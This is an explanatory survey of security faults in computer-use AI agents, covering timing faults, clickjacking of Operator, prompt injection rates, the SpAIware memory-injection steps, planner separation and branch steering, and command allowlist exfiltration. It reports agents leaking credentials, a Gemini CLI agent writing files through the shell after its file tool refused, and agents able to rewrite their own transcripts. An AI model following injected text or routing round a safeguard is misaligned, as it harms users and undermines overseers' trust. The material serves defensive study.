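Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A web page's layout can easily change in that time. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area that a reader would click (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Atomicity for Agents*).

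Jiang and colleagues define the fault formally. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent checks it and s_u its state when the action arrives. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The fault occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The second condition excludes irrelevant changes, such as a clock ticking in the corner.

One study tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases involving changes of layout, changes of data (such as a price), and items that expire (such as a login code). All ten failed the data and expiry cases. Three resisted the layout changes because they read the page's structure and named the element they wanted instead of giving coordinates. An agent that names a button still clicks the right one if it moves, and the action usually fails if the button disappears. Reading the structure was not enough on its own, because Midscene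 also read it but clicked by coordinates and failed the layout cases. Naming the element also doesn't protect against data changes, such as a price rising from $500 to $700 while the "Buy" button stays in place.

A faster model would shorten the gap, but speed is only part of the problem. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four timing failures:

- Missed: the evidence disappears before the agent observes it.
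- Stale: newer evidence is available, but the agent acts on an older observation.
- Invalidated: the action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when it arrives.
- Late: the action arrives after the opportunity has closed.

In one experiment, an agent received the same changing observations on the same schedule under two conditions. It succeeded 96% of the time when its response stayed valid until it acted, and 29% when the task kept moving. In another, a model had to click a moving balloon, and at the higher speeds it always missed. Success rose to 100% when the runtime replaced the click's coordinates with the balloon's latest observed position just before sending the click, although the model took just as long to respond. These are small artificial tasks, but the balloon result shows that the runtime can correct some actions based on outdated observations without a better model.

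*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) also makes the runtime responsible for timing. It defines a stale action as one that was valid when the model generated it but that "the screen, not the agent, invalidated". A separate component decides when the agent should look at the screen.

Another defense is to check the page again immediately before acting. Jiang and colleagues added software that monitors the page's structure and layout while the model selects an action, and cancels the action if something relevant changes. This stopped the fault in all 14 cases, each run ten times, and cut the period of exposure to about 0.13 seconds. Telling the model to be careful about page updates had no measurable effect. A harmless advertisement refresh can also trigger the check and stop the agent.

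Xu's version takes a second screenshot and compares the lists of open windows. With Claude, it blocked all 180 trials in which another program put a window on the screen. It blocked almost none of the trials in which an invisible element appeared inside the web page, because the two screenshots looked the same. Monitoring the page itself is meant to catch that kind of change, but it can't detect another program's window, so a desktop agent would need both checks. But Xu's attacker already runs code in the user's session and could often do harm without the agent. Jiang and colleagues' attacker only has to control a website that the agent visits, which is much easier.

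### A payment form behind a blog button

Microsoft's clickjacking test on OpenAI's Operator is often grouped with these timing faults. Clickjacking means getting someone to click one thing while they believe they are clicking another. Jones and colleagues built a page for a fictional blog with a single visible button, "Enter the blog", aligned exactly with a hidden element from a different site that would submit a simulated payment when clicked. The browser was signed in, and the user had made a harmless request to enter the blog and summarize the latest post.

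Operator found the only visible button on the page and clicked it. The payment form went through under the user's account without Operator asking for confirmation, and the records on the receiving side looked like those of an ordinary click by the user.

The trust boundary between the two websites failed. The blog's author was not authorized to make payments on the other site, but the agent was, and the blog's page directed the agent's click there. Operator correctly located the visible button, and a person watching would have seen it click what the user had asked for.

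Jones and colleagues attribute the case to a time-of-check to time-of-use mismatch and to confusion over whether the user or the agent had acted. The mismatch doesn't quite fit the set-up they describe, because the hidden element could have been in place from the start. In that case s_c = s_u, and the formal condition for a mismatch isn't met. A second screenshot would then have looked the same as the first, but the other measures they recommend would help, such as comparing a button's appearance with the structure beneath it and making the user sign in again before a payment.

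They disclosed the faults to OpenAI, and the Operator team has since put mitigations in place.

### Clicking the wrong object as a security fault

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that clicking the wrong object is a security fault as well as a performance fault. A click carries the user's authority, but an access-control system can't determine from the coordinates alone what the click will do. If agents often misclick, an attack that redirects a click will look like an ordinary mistake.

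They define the fault as follows. The model perceives a screenshot s′ and chooses an action a = f_LLM(s′). A visual confused deputy event occurs when the coordinates in a fall on the element e_actual on the real display, while the model intended to click e_perceived, and

e_perceived ≠ e_actual

They list three causes: the model misjudges where something is, a compromised runtime alters the screenshot, or the screen changes before the click. To demonstrate the second, they altered a screenshot of a security dashboard so that two buttons appeared swapped. A click on the apparent "Acknowledge Alert" button opened the dialog for resetting credentials. A script, rather than a model, made the click that the researchers expected a model to choose. The demonstration therefore shows that an altered screenshot can redirect a click, but it doesn't measure how models respond to one.

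The definition is useful for separating cases that are easy to confuse:

| Case | Does the screen have to change before the click? | Does the click reach an element the model didn't intend? |
|---|---|---|
| A late advertisement covers a link | Yes | Yes |
| The price rises before a click on "Buy" | Yes | No |
| The model misses a small icon | No | Yes |
| Microsoft's hidden payment form | No | Yes |
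| The agent obeys instructions drawn in an image | No | No |

Microsoft's case meets the definition, but it arises because a screenshot doesn't show which element will receive a click. None of the three causes applies, since the model aimed correctly, the screenshot was genuine, and nothing needed to change.

The definition is also broader than the usual meaning of "confused deputy", in which someone without authority benefits from the program's mistake. A model that clicks the wrong toolbar icon meets the definition even if there is no attacker and no harm. The security label seems most useful if the wrong element carries more authority than the right one, such as when "Delete" is next to "Archive".

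Liu and colleagues also appear to overstate how often agents misclick. They say that 56.7% of actions miss their target, citing Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), *OSWorld-MCP*. But Jia and colleagues measured task completion, not click accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3% of tasks, so the 56.7% is probably the share that failed. Agents have also become more accurate at clicking. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with small targets in professional software, Liu and colleagues cite scores between 0.8% and 43.6%. Fu and colleagues report 74.8% for GPT-5.5 unaided and 87.9% when their system lets it zoom in, though about one click in eight still misses.

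Liu and colleagues propose a defense that runs outside the agent and examines each click in two ways. An image check compares the area around the click with stored examples of permitted and restricted buttons. A text check compares the model's written reasoning with examples of acceptable and dangerous intentions. If either check flags the click, the defense blocks it. The whole process takes about 14 milliseconds.

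| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,040 simulated clicks on 260 real screenshots | Caught 87.4% of wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of correct ones |
| 20 scenarios with plain, identical-looking buttons | The image check caught no dangerous clicks; the text check caught them all |
| 13 scenarios adapted from OS-Harm, a safety benchmark | Blocked all 7 harmful actions and 2 of the 6 safe ones |

In the first test, three quarters of the clicks were wrong, far more than a good agent would produce. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 clicks with the 87.9% accuracy that Fu and colleagues report, and that the check performs as it did in the test. The check would stop about 106 of the 121 wrong clicks but also about 98 of the 879 correct ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

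The other two results should also be read with care. The text check got its perfect score on reasoning that openly described the danger, such as sending stolen keys. A deceived agent would more likely write that it was sending the weekly report. Liu and colleagues call six of the seven OS-Harm catches "coincidental" because the buttons looked dangerous regardless of what the agent meant to do. The seventh was a real mismatch between intention and target. The image check would also need its own picture of the real display to detect an altered screenshot, since a copy from the compromised runtime would contain the same alteration.

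### Is the display part of the agent?

Including the display makes sense because a click's effect depends on what is on the screen. If the system ends at the model's output, the model's click in Microsoft's test counts as correct and the payment falls outside the analysis. Ordinary software between the model and the screen also causes many failures, which an analysis of the model alone would miss. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it studied to tools that gave the agent evidence that was nonexistent, out of date or unconnected to the live target. For example, one desktop agent's tool always reported a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size.

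Some of the best repairs also depend on the software that draws the screen. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could carry out a click only if its target still matches a condition sent with it. That would close the remaining 0.13-second gap, but the browser would then be part of the trusted computing base.

The argument against counting screen content as part of the agent is that the people who produce that content are the ones an analyst most needs to suspect. If every advertisement and web page counts as part of the agent, a deceptive overlay becomes an internal defect, and the analysis has no trust boundary where the attack entered. The agent's developer also can't vouch for other people's apps.

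Both arguments are sound because "the display" covers two things. The software that captures the screen, delivers clicks and decides which element receives them belongs inside the boundary, because the agent can't act correctly if that software fails. The pages, messages and app windows on the screen belong outside, as untrusted input. A browser falls on both sides, with its engine inside and the pages it shows outside.

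Drawing the line there doesn't settle what to trust. Jones and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the agent platform, so an altered screenshot falls outside their analysis. Liu and colleagues treat the runtime as untrusted and count the same alteration among their three main causes. Zejian Chen and colleagues write that the choice of observation channels determines what an agent can know, verify and trust enough to act on. Writing only "the agent sees the screen" leaves all three unspecified.

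## Planning, context and memory

Everything the agent reads ends up in the model's context, the text and images it works from when it chooses an action. The runtime assembles this context afresh for each turn. In the expense claim, it might contain the following:

| Part of the context | In the expense claim | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions | "Ask before submitting a form" | The company that makes the product |
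| User's request | "File this month's claim" | The user |
| Screen content | The expense form and anything else that is open | Site owners, advertisers, other programs |
| Tool results | The text of an email or a PDF | Whoever sent it |
| Stored notes | "Taxi receipts go under Travel" | The agent, using whatever it read earlier |

Strangers can influence the stored notes too, because the agent may save something that a stranger wrote.

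### One stream of tokens

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part begins and ends, and they can train the model to give the system prompt priority over a web page. But the markers are tokens too, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training. No mechanism prevents it from treating a sentence in a PDF as a request.

Engineers solved a similar problem in older software by separating instructions from data with a mechanism outside the data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two examples. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and block anything stored there from running. A database can accept a query as a fixed template and take the customer's text separately, so a command typed into the "name" field is stored as a name. Both protections work regardless of what the data says. The paper conjectures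 that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that the model itself must enforce, as they have with markers and with detectors that look for hidden instructions.

Agents are harder to protect because they should follow some of the instructions they find. An expense site may display "Upload receipts before entering totals", and a user may ask the agent to follow the steps in an email from the finance department. A filter that removed every instruction from outside text would break both tasks. To decide which instructions to follow, an agent needs to know who wrote them. A browser can usually identify the web address a script came from, but an agent often can't determine where a sentence in its context came from.

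Information in the context can also get out through the model's written reasoning, if someone other than the user can read it.

### Should an analysis trust the model?

An analyst can treat the model either as a component that its developer should make robust or as an untrusted component whose output something else must check.

The best argument for robustness is that only the model can interpret the meaning of the text. A permission check can detect that the agent is attaching a file to a form, but it may not be able to distinguish a hotel bill from a tax return. A model that recognizes a malicious request can refuse it even if nobody wrote a rule for that case, and the user loses no features.

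Models have also improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives much lower figures on a different test, which measures how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts. For that test, the security company Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks, collected from public competitions, in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and computer use.

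| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among the other companies' models in the comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most were between 24% and 53%. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

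The average hides a weakness that matters for computer use. Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 0.0% for tool use and 0.3% for coding, but 4.1% when the agent worked through a graphical interface. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 4.1% after 15 attempts would imply a chance of about 0.28% per attempt. An attacker would then have a 24% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and 94% within 1,000. The true chance probably rises more slowly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, but an attacker can send 1,000 emails very cheaply.

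The figures also depend on which attacks the test includes. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier edition of the Gray Swan test. In the September edition used in Anthropic's report, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model scored 4.8%. Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. The newer attacks are the most likely reason. Anthropic also leaves out models that the competitors had targeted, because attacks tailored to a model work better against it. That makes the comparison fairer, but it means the 1.0% for Fable 5.1 measures attacks that people wrote for other models. That result also rests on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs.

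PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test of long office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio, found higher rates and a different ranking. Attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time against the newer Claude Fable 5.2, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a commercial reason to find attacks that work, and Anthropic has one to publish tests on which its models do well. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a low rate on one test is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

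The argument for treating the model as untrusted is that even a very low attack success rate doesn't limit what an attacker can do. Researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models robust, and attackers kept finding ways around the defenses.

Resistance to injection doesn't help if the user passes on the attacker's instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step asked the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, the defenses had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's file and network access would have stopped the transfer.

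Limits outside the model can fail too. Somebody has to write the policy correctly, and a policy strict enough to stop every leak will also stop legitimate work. This is a good reason to keep making models more robust, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a robust model reduces the burden on other defenses. But these problems don't show that a model can do without outside limits, and Anthropic writes that protection in the model "can't stand alone".

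When listing threats, it is safer to start by treating the model as untrusted. If this is too pessimistic, the analyst will have examined some attacks that rarely succeed, whereas misplaced trust would leave out whatever a manipulated model could do with the user's accounts. The measured rates can then help estimate how often each threat is likely to occur.

### Memory that outlives the session

An agent's memory is an input that lasts beyond the session in which the agent acquired it. The runtime saves part of the internal state hₜ, most of which would otherwise disappear when the task ends, and adds it to the context of later tasks. Ada Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack on memory: memory extraction, which recovers private information from it, and memory injection, which plants records for the agent to retrieve later.

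The 2024 attack on ChatGPT's Mac app mentioned earlier, known as SpAIware, was a memory injection. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on a security research blog, describes what happened:

1. The user asked ChatGPT to analyze an untrusted document or opened an untrusted website.
2. Text in that content led ChatGPT to save a new entry in "Memories", the feature that stores facts and preferences about the user.
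3. ChatGPT loaded the entry into each new conversation and treated it as an instruction.
4. From then on, the app sent the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker's server, hidden in requests for an invisible image.

The attack crossed a trust boundary at the second step, when a stranger's text entered a store that ChatGPT treated as the user's own preferences, and another at the fourth, when private conversations left the app. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's September 2024 fix blocked the image route for sending conversations out, but a website or document could still save false memories.

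The researcher first reported in May 2024 that a website could plant memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one. In June, the researcher showed the planted memory leaking data, and OpenAI treated the leak as a vulnerability. If an analyst defines the protected system to include the memory store, the first report already describes a security failure, because an outsider has changed trusted data.

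This attack would be hard to find by analyzing only one session. In the session with the hostile page, ChatGPT saves a note, which is normal behavior. The harm continues in later sessions, when there may be no hostile content on the screen. Someone investigating the leak would need to know where the note came from. Closing the conversation or avoiding the website wouldn't remove the note. Embrace The Red advises users to check their stored memories regularly and delete any that look wrong.

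A single-session analysis would also understate the harm the attack could do, because it would cover only the files and accounts available when the agent read the page. If the expense agent saves a false note in March and the user connects a bank account in June, the note can affect how the agent uses that account. Success rates per attempt also understate the harm, because a planted note counts as one success even if the agent reloads it every day for a year.

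The labels from the earlier discussion of information flow make the problem more precise. Let mₙ be the memory after session n and rₙ everything the agent read during that session. If the model may have used any of it when writing its notes, the safe assumption is

L(mₙ) = L(mₙ₋₁) ∪ L(rₙ)

Labels can be added to the agent's memory but never removed, so one untrusted page makes the whole memory untrusted from then on, unless the runtime records the source of each note separately.

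An agent's memory includes more than the product feature called "memory." Anthropic lists project files that the agent reads at start-up, shared work folders and the saved state of scheduled agents, and warns that an injection in any of them returns each time the agent starts. It also says that a main agent may trust a helper agent's summary more than the web page it summarizes, because the summary appears to come from within the same system. Saved notes can similarly make outside text look like the agent's own.

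### A planner that never sees the screen

Another way to protect the agent is to keep untrusted text away from the part that decides what to do. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted an earlier system called CaMeL, which did this for agents that use text-based tools. Their version for computer use has three main parts:

- The planner is a language model that receives the user's request and a list of functions. Before any part of the system looks at the screen, it writes a complete plan in the form of a short program.
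- The perception model reads screenshots and page structure and answers questions written into the plan, such as where the "Submit" button is.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the plan. It puts the perception model's answers into variables and uses them in later steps, but never shows them to the planner.

In the expense claim, the plan might request a description of the screen and then check it against the statement "the expense form is open". The check returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter follows the branch the planner wrote for that answer. If the answer is OK, the branch might request the position of the "Amount" field, click there and type the total. If the answer is FAIL, the branch might open the expense site and try again.

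Because the planner can't see what the agent encounters, it has to prepare for many situations that never arise. The plans averaged 41 function calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches in an earlier test with text-based tools. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run didn't use.

The design guarantees **control flow integrity**, meaning that only the planner determines which functions can run, in what order and under what conditions. Text on the screen can't add a step to the plan. For example, if the plan has no step for uploading a file, hidden text in a receipt can't add one, even if it fools the perception model.

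The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't reach the planner. The emailed prompt that fooled Anthropic's employee would go straight to the planner as the user's request. If a product also loaded saved notes into the planner's prompt, a note planted by a web page would arrive as trusted text, and the separation would no longer help.

The perception model's answers also remain open to attack. An attacker who influences them can change a value that the plan uses or send the plan down a different branch, which Foerster and colleagues call **branch steering**. In one of their tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a routine step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to a site that the attacker controlled. The attacker changed the target of the click without adding any steps to the planner's plan.

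This weakness is more serious for computer use than for text-based tools. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but a click's effect depends on what is on the screen, so ensuring that the agent makes only planned clicks does not ensure that those clicks do what was planned. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data-flow policies for this reason.

Two other checks proved unreliable in tests. Comparing the perception model's answer with the page's structure stopped the fake cookie notice in one common type of advertisement but not in another, where the structure also described it as a cookie notice. Asking a second, independent model to confirm the answer either missed attacks or blocked too many harmless tasks. Advertisements with specially altered pixels got past both checks. Redirecting a bank transfer would be harder than exploiting cookie notices, because it would require several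 false answers that fit a specific plan, while almost every browsing task includes a step for cookie notices.

The separation also makes the agent less capable. Foerster and colleagues report that it retains up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, but that figure needs some explanation. They took 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and browser work, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete in the ordinary way. With the separation, the agent completed:

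| Plans tried per task | Tasks completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 of 109 | 28.4% |
| 3 | 57 of 109 | 52.3% |
| 5 | 62 of 109 | 56.9% |

The 57% figure counts a task as complete if any of five plans succeeded. A benchmark can reset the computer between attempts, but an agent that tried five plans on a real expense claim might submit it several times. Users would see the 57% rate only if something could pick the right plan in advance, so the single-plan figure is closer to what they would get today.

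The paper also reports a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open-source model. The improved score uses three plans per task, while the baseline appears to use one ordinary run. Both scores include 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as successes by default. With only one plan, the separated agent completed 15.0% of the remaining tasks, compared with about 17.7% for the ordinary agent.

These performance losses may shrink as models improve. On the same 60 tasks with five plans each, scores with three quite different perception models were within 3.3 percentage points of one another, while the choice of planner made a large difference. Foerster and colleagues conclude that planners that reason better will recover more of the lost performance without weakening the guarantee. Token use is modestly higher, at 1.88 times that of the ordinary agent, but the second model's check raises it to 6.57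 times.

A better planner wouldn't help when a task's steps are in untrusted text. If the user asks the agent to follow the finance department's emailed instructions, the planner can't write the plan without reading the email, and reading it would break the separation between the planner and untrusted text.

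## Tools and actions: what the agent can cause

An agent can carry out most steps of a plan through more than one interface. To save a copy of the expense claim, the agent could click through the browser's save window, call a function that writes files, or run a command. All three put the file in the same folder, but they differ in how much a single action can do, what the log records, and whether anyone can reverse the action.

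### Five action interfaces

A shell is a program that runs typed commands. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to external tools and data sources. Programs called servers provide them.

| Interface | Reach of one action | What the log shows | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and keyboard | Whatever the control under the pointer does, in almost any program | Coordinates or keystrokes, which mean little without the screenshot | Depends on the application |
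| Browser control | One link, field or form, on any site where the browser is signed in | The element's name and the page's address | Depends on the site |
| Application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another's functions | One named operation, possibly on many records | The operation and its arguments | Only if the service offers a reverse operation |
| Shell command | Any file, program or connection the account can use | The command's text, but not everything it sets off | Often none |
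| MCP tool | Whatever the server does with the request | The tool's name and arguments, but not the server's own actions | Depends on the server |

An agent can reach the most software through the mouse and keyboard. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes graphical interfaces as a way into old and proprietary programs that have no usable API. However, working this way leaves a poor log of what the agent did. *Tactile* (2026) presents a control layer for desktop agents that is meant to improve the log by recording which button or piece of text the agent selected, what it did there and what evidence followed.

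Graphical programs also often have confirmation windows and an undo command, whereas some shell commands delete data immediately and permanently, as *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) points out. But a confirmation window helps only if the agent treats it as a warning, and the same paper describes agents that handle "Confirm Delete" just like "Next".

Whether an agent's edit to a file is reversible can depend on which tool the agent used. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, says the rewind feature can undo changes made with the agent's file-editing tools but doesn't track files that shell commands modify.

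MCP tools are the hardest to judge from their names, because someone else may write and run them. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Shiping Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, notes that a tool may do more than its declared interface describes. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) notes that a tool's behavior can also change later while its interface stays the same. It cites a measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, about 41% of which offered tools without any authentication, so a stranger could call the same tools as the agent.

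It is no longer safe to assume that an agent limited to a mouse is less capable than one with an API. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared graphical interfaces with APIs in four competitions, using the same model, inputs and software operations for each pair. Scores through the two interfaces were within four points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the graphical interface scored higher in two of the four competitions. Removing the API therefore may not make an agent less capable, but it does make the agent's actions harder to log.

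Reversing a whole task is harder than reversing one action. The expense agent can delete the PDFs it downloaded, but it can't recall a submitted claim from the employer's server. Li and colleagues found no mechanism in the agents they studied that makes a series of steps succeed or fail together, as a database transaction does. If the site's confirmation gets lost, the agent can't determine whether the claim went through, and retrying might file it twice. With bundled actions, where one request triggers a whole routine, it may be unclear which steps had already run when the routine failed.

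### Why a click can carry high authority

Zejian Chen and colleagues distinguish two easily confused properties of an action, how abstract it is and how much authority it carries. Any combination of the two is possible.

| | Little authority | Much authority |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level action | Scrolling through the inbox | Clicking "Approve payment" |
| High-level action | Asking a service for today's exchange rate | Running a command that deletes a folder |

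The payment click can complete the transaction because earlier steps have already signed in to the account, chosen the recipient and entered the amount. An API call for the same payment would normally include the recipient and amount, so a check could read them from the call itself.

An action's effects depend on both the action itself and the state of the computer and its accounts. When an API call has precise arguments, they determine much of its effect, but the effect of a click depends almost entirely on that state. A rule that requires approval for every shell command but not for clicks therefore sorts actions by their form. Under this rule, the agent would need approval to list the contents of a folder from the shell, but not to click a button that empties a bank account.

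### Nine capability surfaces

*Clawed and Dangerous* lists nine **capability surfaces**, which are kinds of resource that an agent may affect by using its tools, whatever form its actions take. The table applies them to the expense claim on a personal laptop. The last column assumes that the runtime offers a shell and that only the permissions of the user's own account limit the agent.

| Capability surface | What the claim needs | What else may be within reach |
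|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | The receipts and the saved copy | The user's tax return and other documents |
| Shell and processes | Nothing | Any program the user can run |
| Network | The mail service and the expense site | Any other address |
| Browser | Two signed-in sites | The bank and the online shop |
| Credentials | The existing sign-ins | Passwords and access tokens stored on the laptop |
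| Cloud resources | Nothing | Servers or storage the user manages |
| Code repositories and build systems | Nothing | Any software project the user can change |
| Memory stores | Perhaps a note about expense categories | Notes from unrelated tasks |
| Physical actuators | Nothing | Devices the user controls through an app |

Shiping Chen and colleagues distinguish these surfaces from trust boundaries. A trust boundary is where control passes from one party to another, and a capability surface is what that party can then affect. They identify seven boundaries:

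- between the user and the agent;
- between outside content and the agent;
- between planning and execution;
- between the agent and its tools;
- between the runtime and the host computer;
- between memory and future sessions;
- between the software supply chain and the organization that uses it.

When the expense agent follows instructions in the attacker's PDF and attaches a private document, the attacker gains control at the boundary between outside content and the agent. The damage depends largely on which files the agent can reach. The attacker gets only a receipt if the laptop holds nothing else, but may get the tax return if the agent runs on the user's real laptop. A defender can either make the agent less likely to follow text in a PDF or put the tax return out of its reach.

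A single tool call can also expose several surfaces. For example, one call to attach a file to the web form uses the filesystem, the browser session and the network.

The nine surfaces make a good checklist, particularly for spotting where the agent has extensive access that the task doesn't need, but they are too coarse to serve as permissions. Reading a newsletter and approving a bank transfer both fall under "browser", and a session cookie could count as part of the browser or as a credential. For an agent that works mostly on websites, the browser row contains most of what the user would want to protect, so it needs to be divided by account and operation.

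### Why a list of tools does not bound the effects

A description of the action layer that only names the agent's tools, such as reading email, controlling a browser and saving files, does not specify most of the agent's possible effects, even though the list looks complete and a developer can check it against the code.

A tool's name reveals little about any particular use of it. Permission to send mail doesn't determine which message goes to whom, or how the agent will do the job. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that can process records locally or use a hosted service, which would disclose the records to another party. Similarly, if a receipt arrives in the wrong format, the expense agent could convert the file on the laptop or upload it to a free conversion website. Uploading it would give the receipt to a third party,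 even though the agent would be using only the permitted browser.

Different tools can also produce the same effect. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, describe an agent that is allowed to grant read access to one code repository. The graphical dialog has a check behind it, but an equivalent command changes the same stored settings without passing through that check. In such cases, removing or guarding only one tool doesn't change what the agent can cause.

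Limiting each agent does not set the same limit on the task as a whole. Wei and Xiong observe that two agents allowed one purchase each can make two purchases between them.

The deepest problem is that actions change the state in which later actions run. Starting from state s₀, the effects an agent can reach are

R(s₀) = ⋃ E(aₖ, sₖ₋₁)

where the union covers every step k of every possible sequence of permitted actions, and sₖ₋₁ is the state just before step k. A list of tools fixes which actions can appear in the sequences. An analyst who then considers what each action would do today has worked out only the first step of each sequence, E(a, s₀), and may miss effects that become possible at the fifth.

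### Ordinary browser actions that ran an attacker's code

In Microsoft's tests of OpenAI's Operator, Jones and colleagues hid instructions in what looked like a helpful post on a technical forum. Operator was working in a hardened browser inside a container, which isolates its programs from the rest of the machine. Following the post, it opened a web-based editor, saved some files and later opened a document it had downloaded.

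Opening the document ran code the attacker had chosen, because one of the saved files had changed how the system handled documents of that type. None of these steps looks dangerous, and the attack needed no memory bug or special privileges.

The attacker first gained control when the forum post entered the agent's context. The browser's file access then let the attack go from storing data to running a program. In the notation above, opening a document in s₀ displays text, but opening it after the earlier steps runs a program. A check that judged each action as if nothing had happened before it would have approved the whole sequence.

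The code ran inside the container, so the test doesn't show an escape to a user's own computer. The Operator team has since strengthened the sandbox, blocked access to sensitive locations and filtered the creation of files that could cause lasting changes to the system. All three measures restrict what the agent can do to particular resources, and none requires deciding whether saving files is safe in general.

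### A permitted command that carried data out

In the Claude Code case, a single permitted command was enough to leak data. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it kept a list of commands it considered safe to run without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an attacker could hide instructions in a code file telling the agent to read secrets, such as access keys, and then run one of the commands on that list. The command is normally used to test a network connection, but the small amount of information it sends to outside servers could include the secrets.

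The US government's National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* (August 2025), attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates its severity as high, at 7.1 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker first had to get untrusted text into the agent's context. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4 and later forced users off versions older than 1.0.24, so it no longer affects current users. The general problem persisted after the fix, since GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) records a similar leak through a website that Claude Code had approved in advance.

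*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies the 2025 case as a failure of information flow and of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. It doesn't list a failure to check every request. The approval system could examine the command and still let it through, because someone had judged the command safe based on its usual purpose. The trust boundary that failed was between the developer's machine and the outside network, and the list of safe commands didn't account for it.

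### Checks that sit in single tools

These two cases could be isolated mistakes, but Li and colleagues looked for systematic problems. Their map of 116 operating-system mechanisms rests mostly on documents and design, so they ran thirteen experiments on three command-line coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI) to see where the products enforce their limits in practice.

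Of the 25 mechanisms they tested, 16 matched the analysis, seven needed a more precise description, and the verdict changed for the other two, as already mentioned.

Each run started in a fresh container with no internet access, and all three products used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly, so any blocking had to come from the software around the model. In other runs, the model chose the tool calls, and the researchers repeated each of these runs five times.

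The main finding is that, in the mode that skips approval requests, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write a file outside the project folder, but a shell command succeeded. In the other two products, both methods worked. When the model was in control, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four times after its file tool had refused. No attacker was involved; the agent used the shell to finish its task.

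The check was in the file tool, so it covered only requests that went through that tool. A check on the running program and any programs it starts would also have covered the shell. Codex CLI has this kind of check in its default mode, where the operating system's kernel enforces the limits. Guidance from the University of Vermont warns Claude Code users that the file tools and the shell reach the same files, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other.

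Network access followed the same pattern. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which computer they are contacting, but a shell command could reach an internal computer under all three products. Codex CLI has no fetch tool, and its agent reached that computer in five runs out of five. Gemini CLI's agent did so once. Claude Code's never tried, which doesn't show that it would have been blocked. All three products ran the same model, so the difference probably comes from the instructions and tools that each one supplies, though the experiment didn't separate their effects.

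Several other results bear on what an agent's actions can cause and on how far anyone can trust the record of them:

- Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts in the mode that skips approvals, so a readable log isn't necessarily a reliable one.
- Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success while the process kept running.
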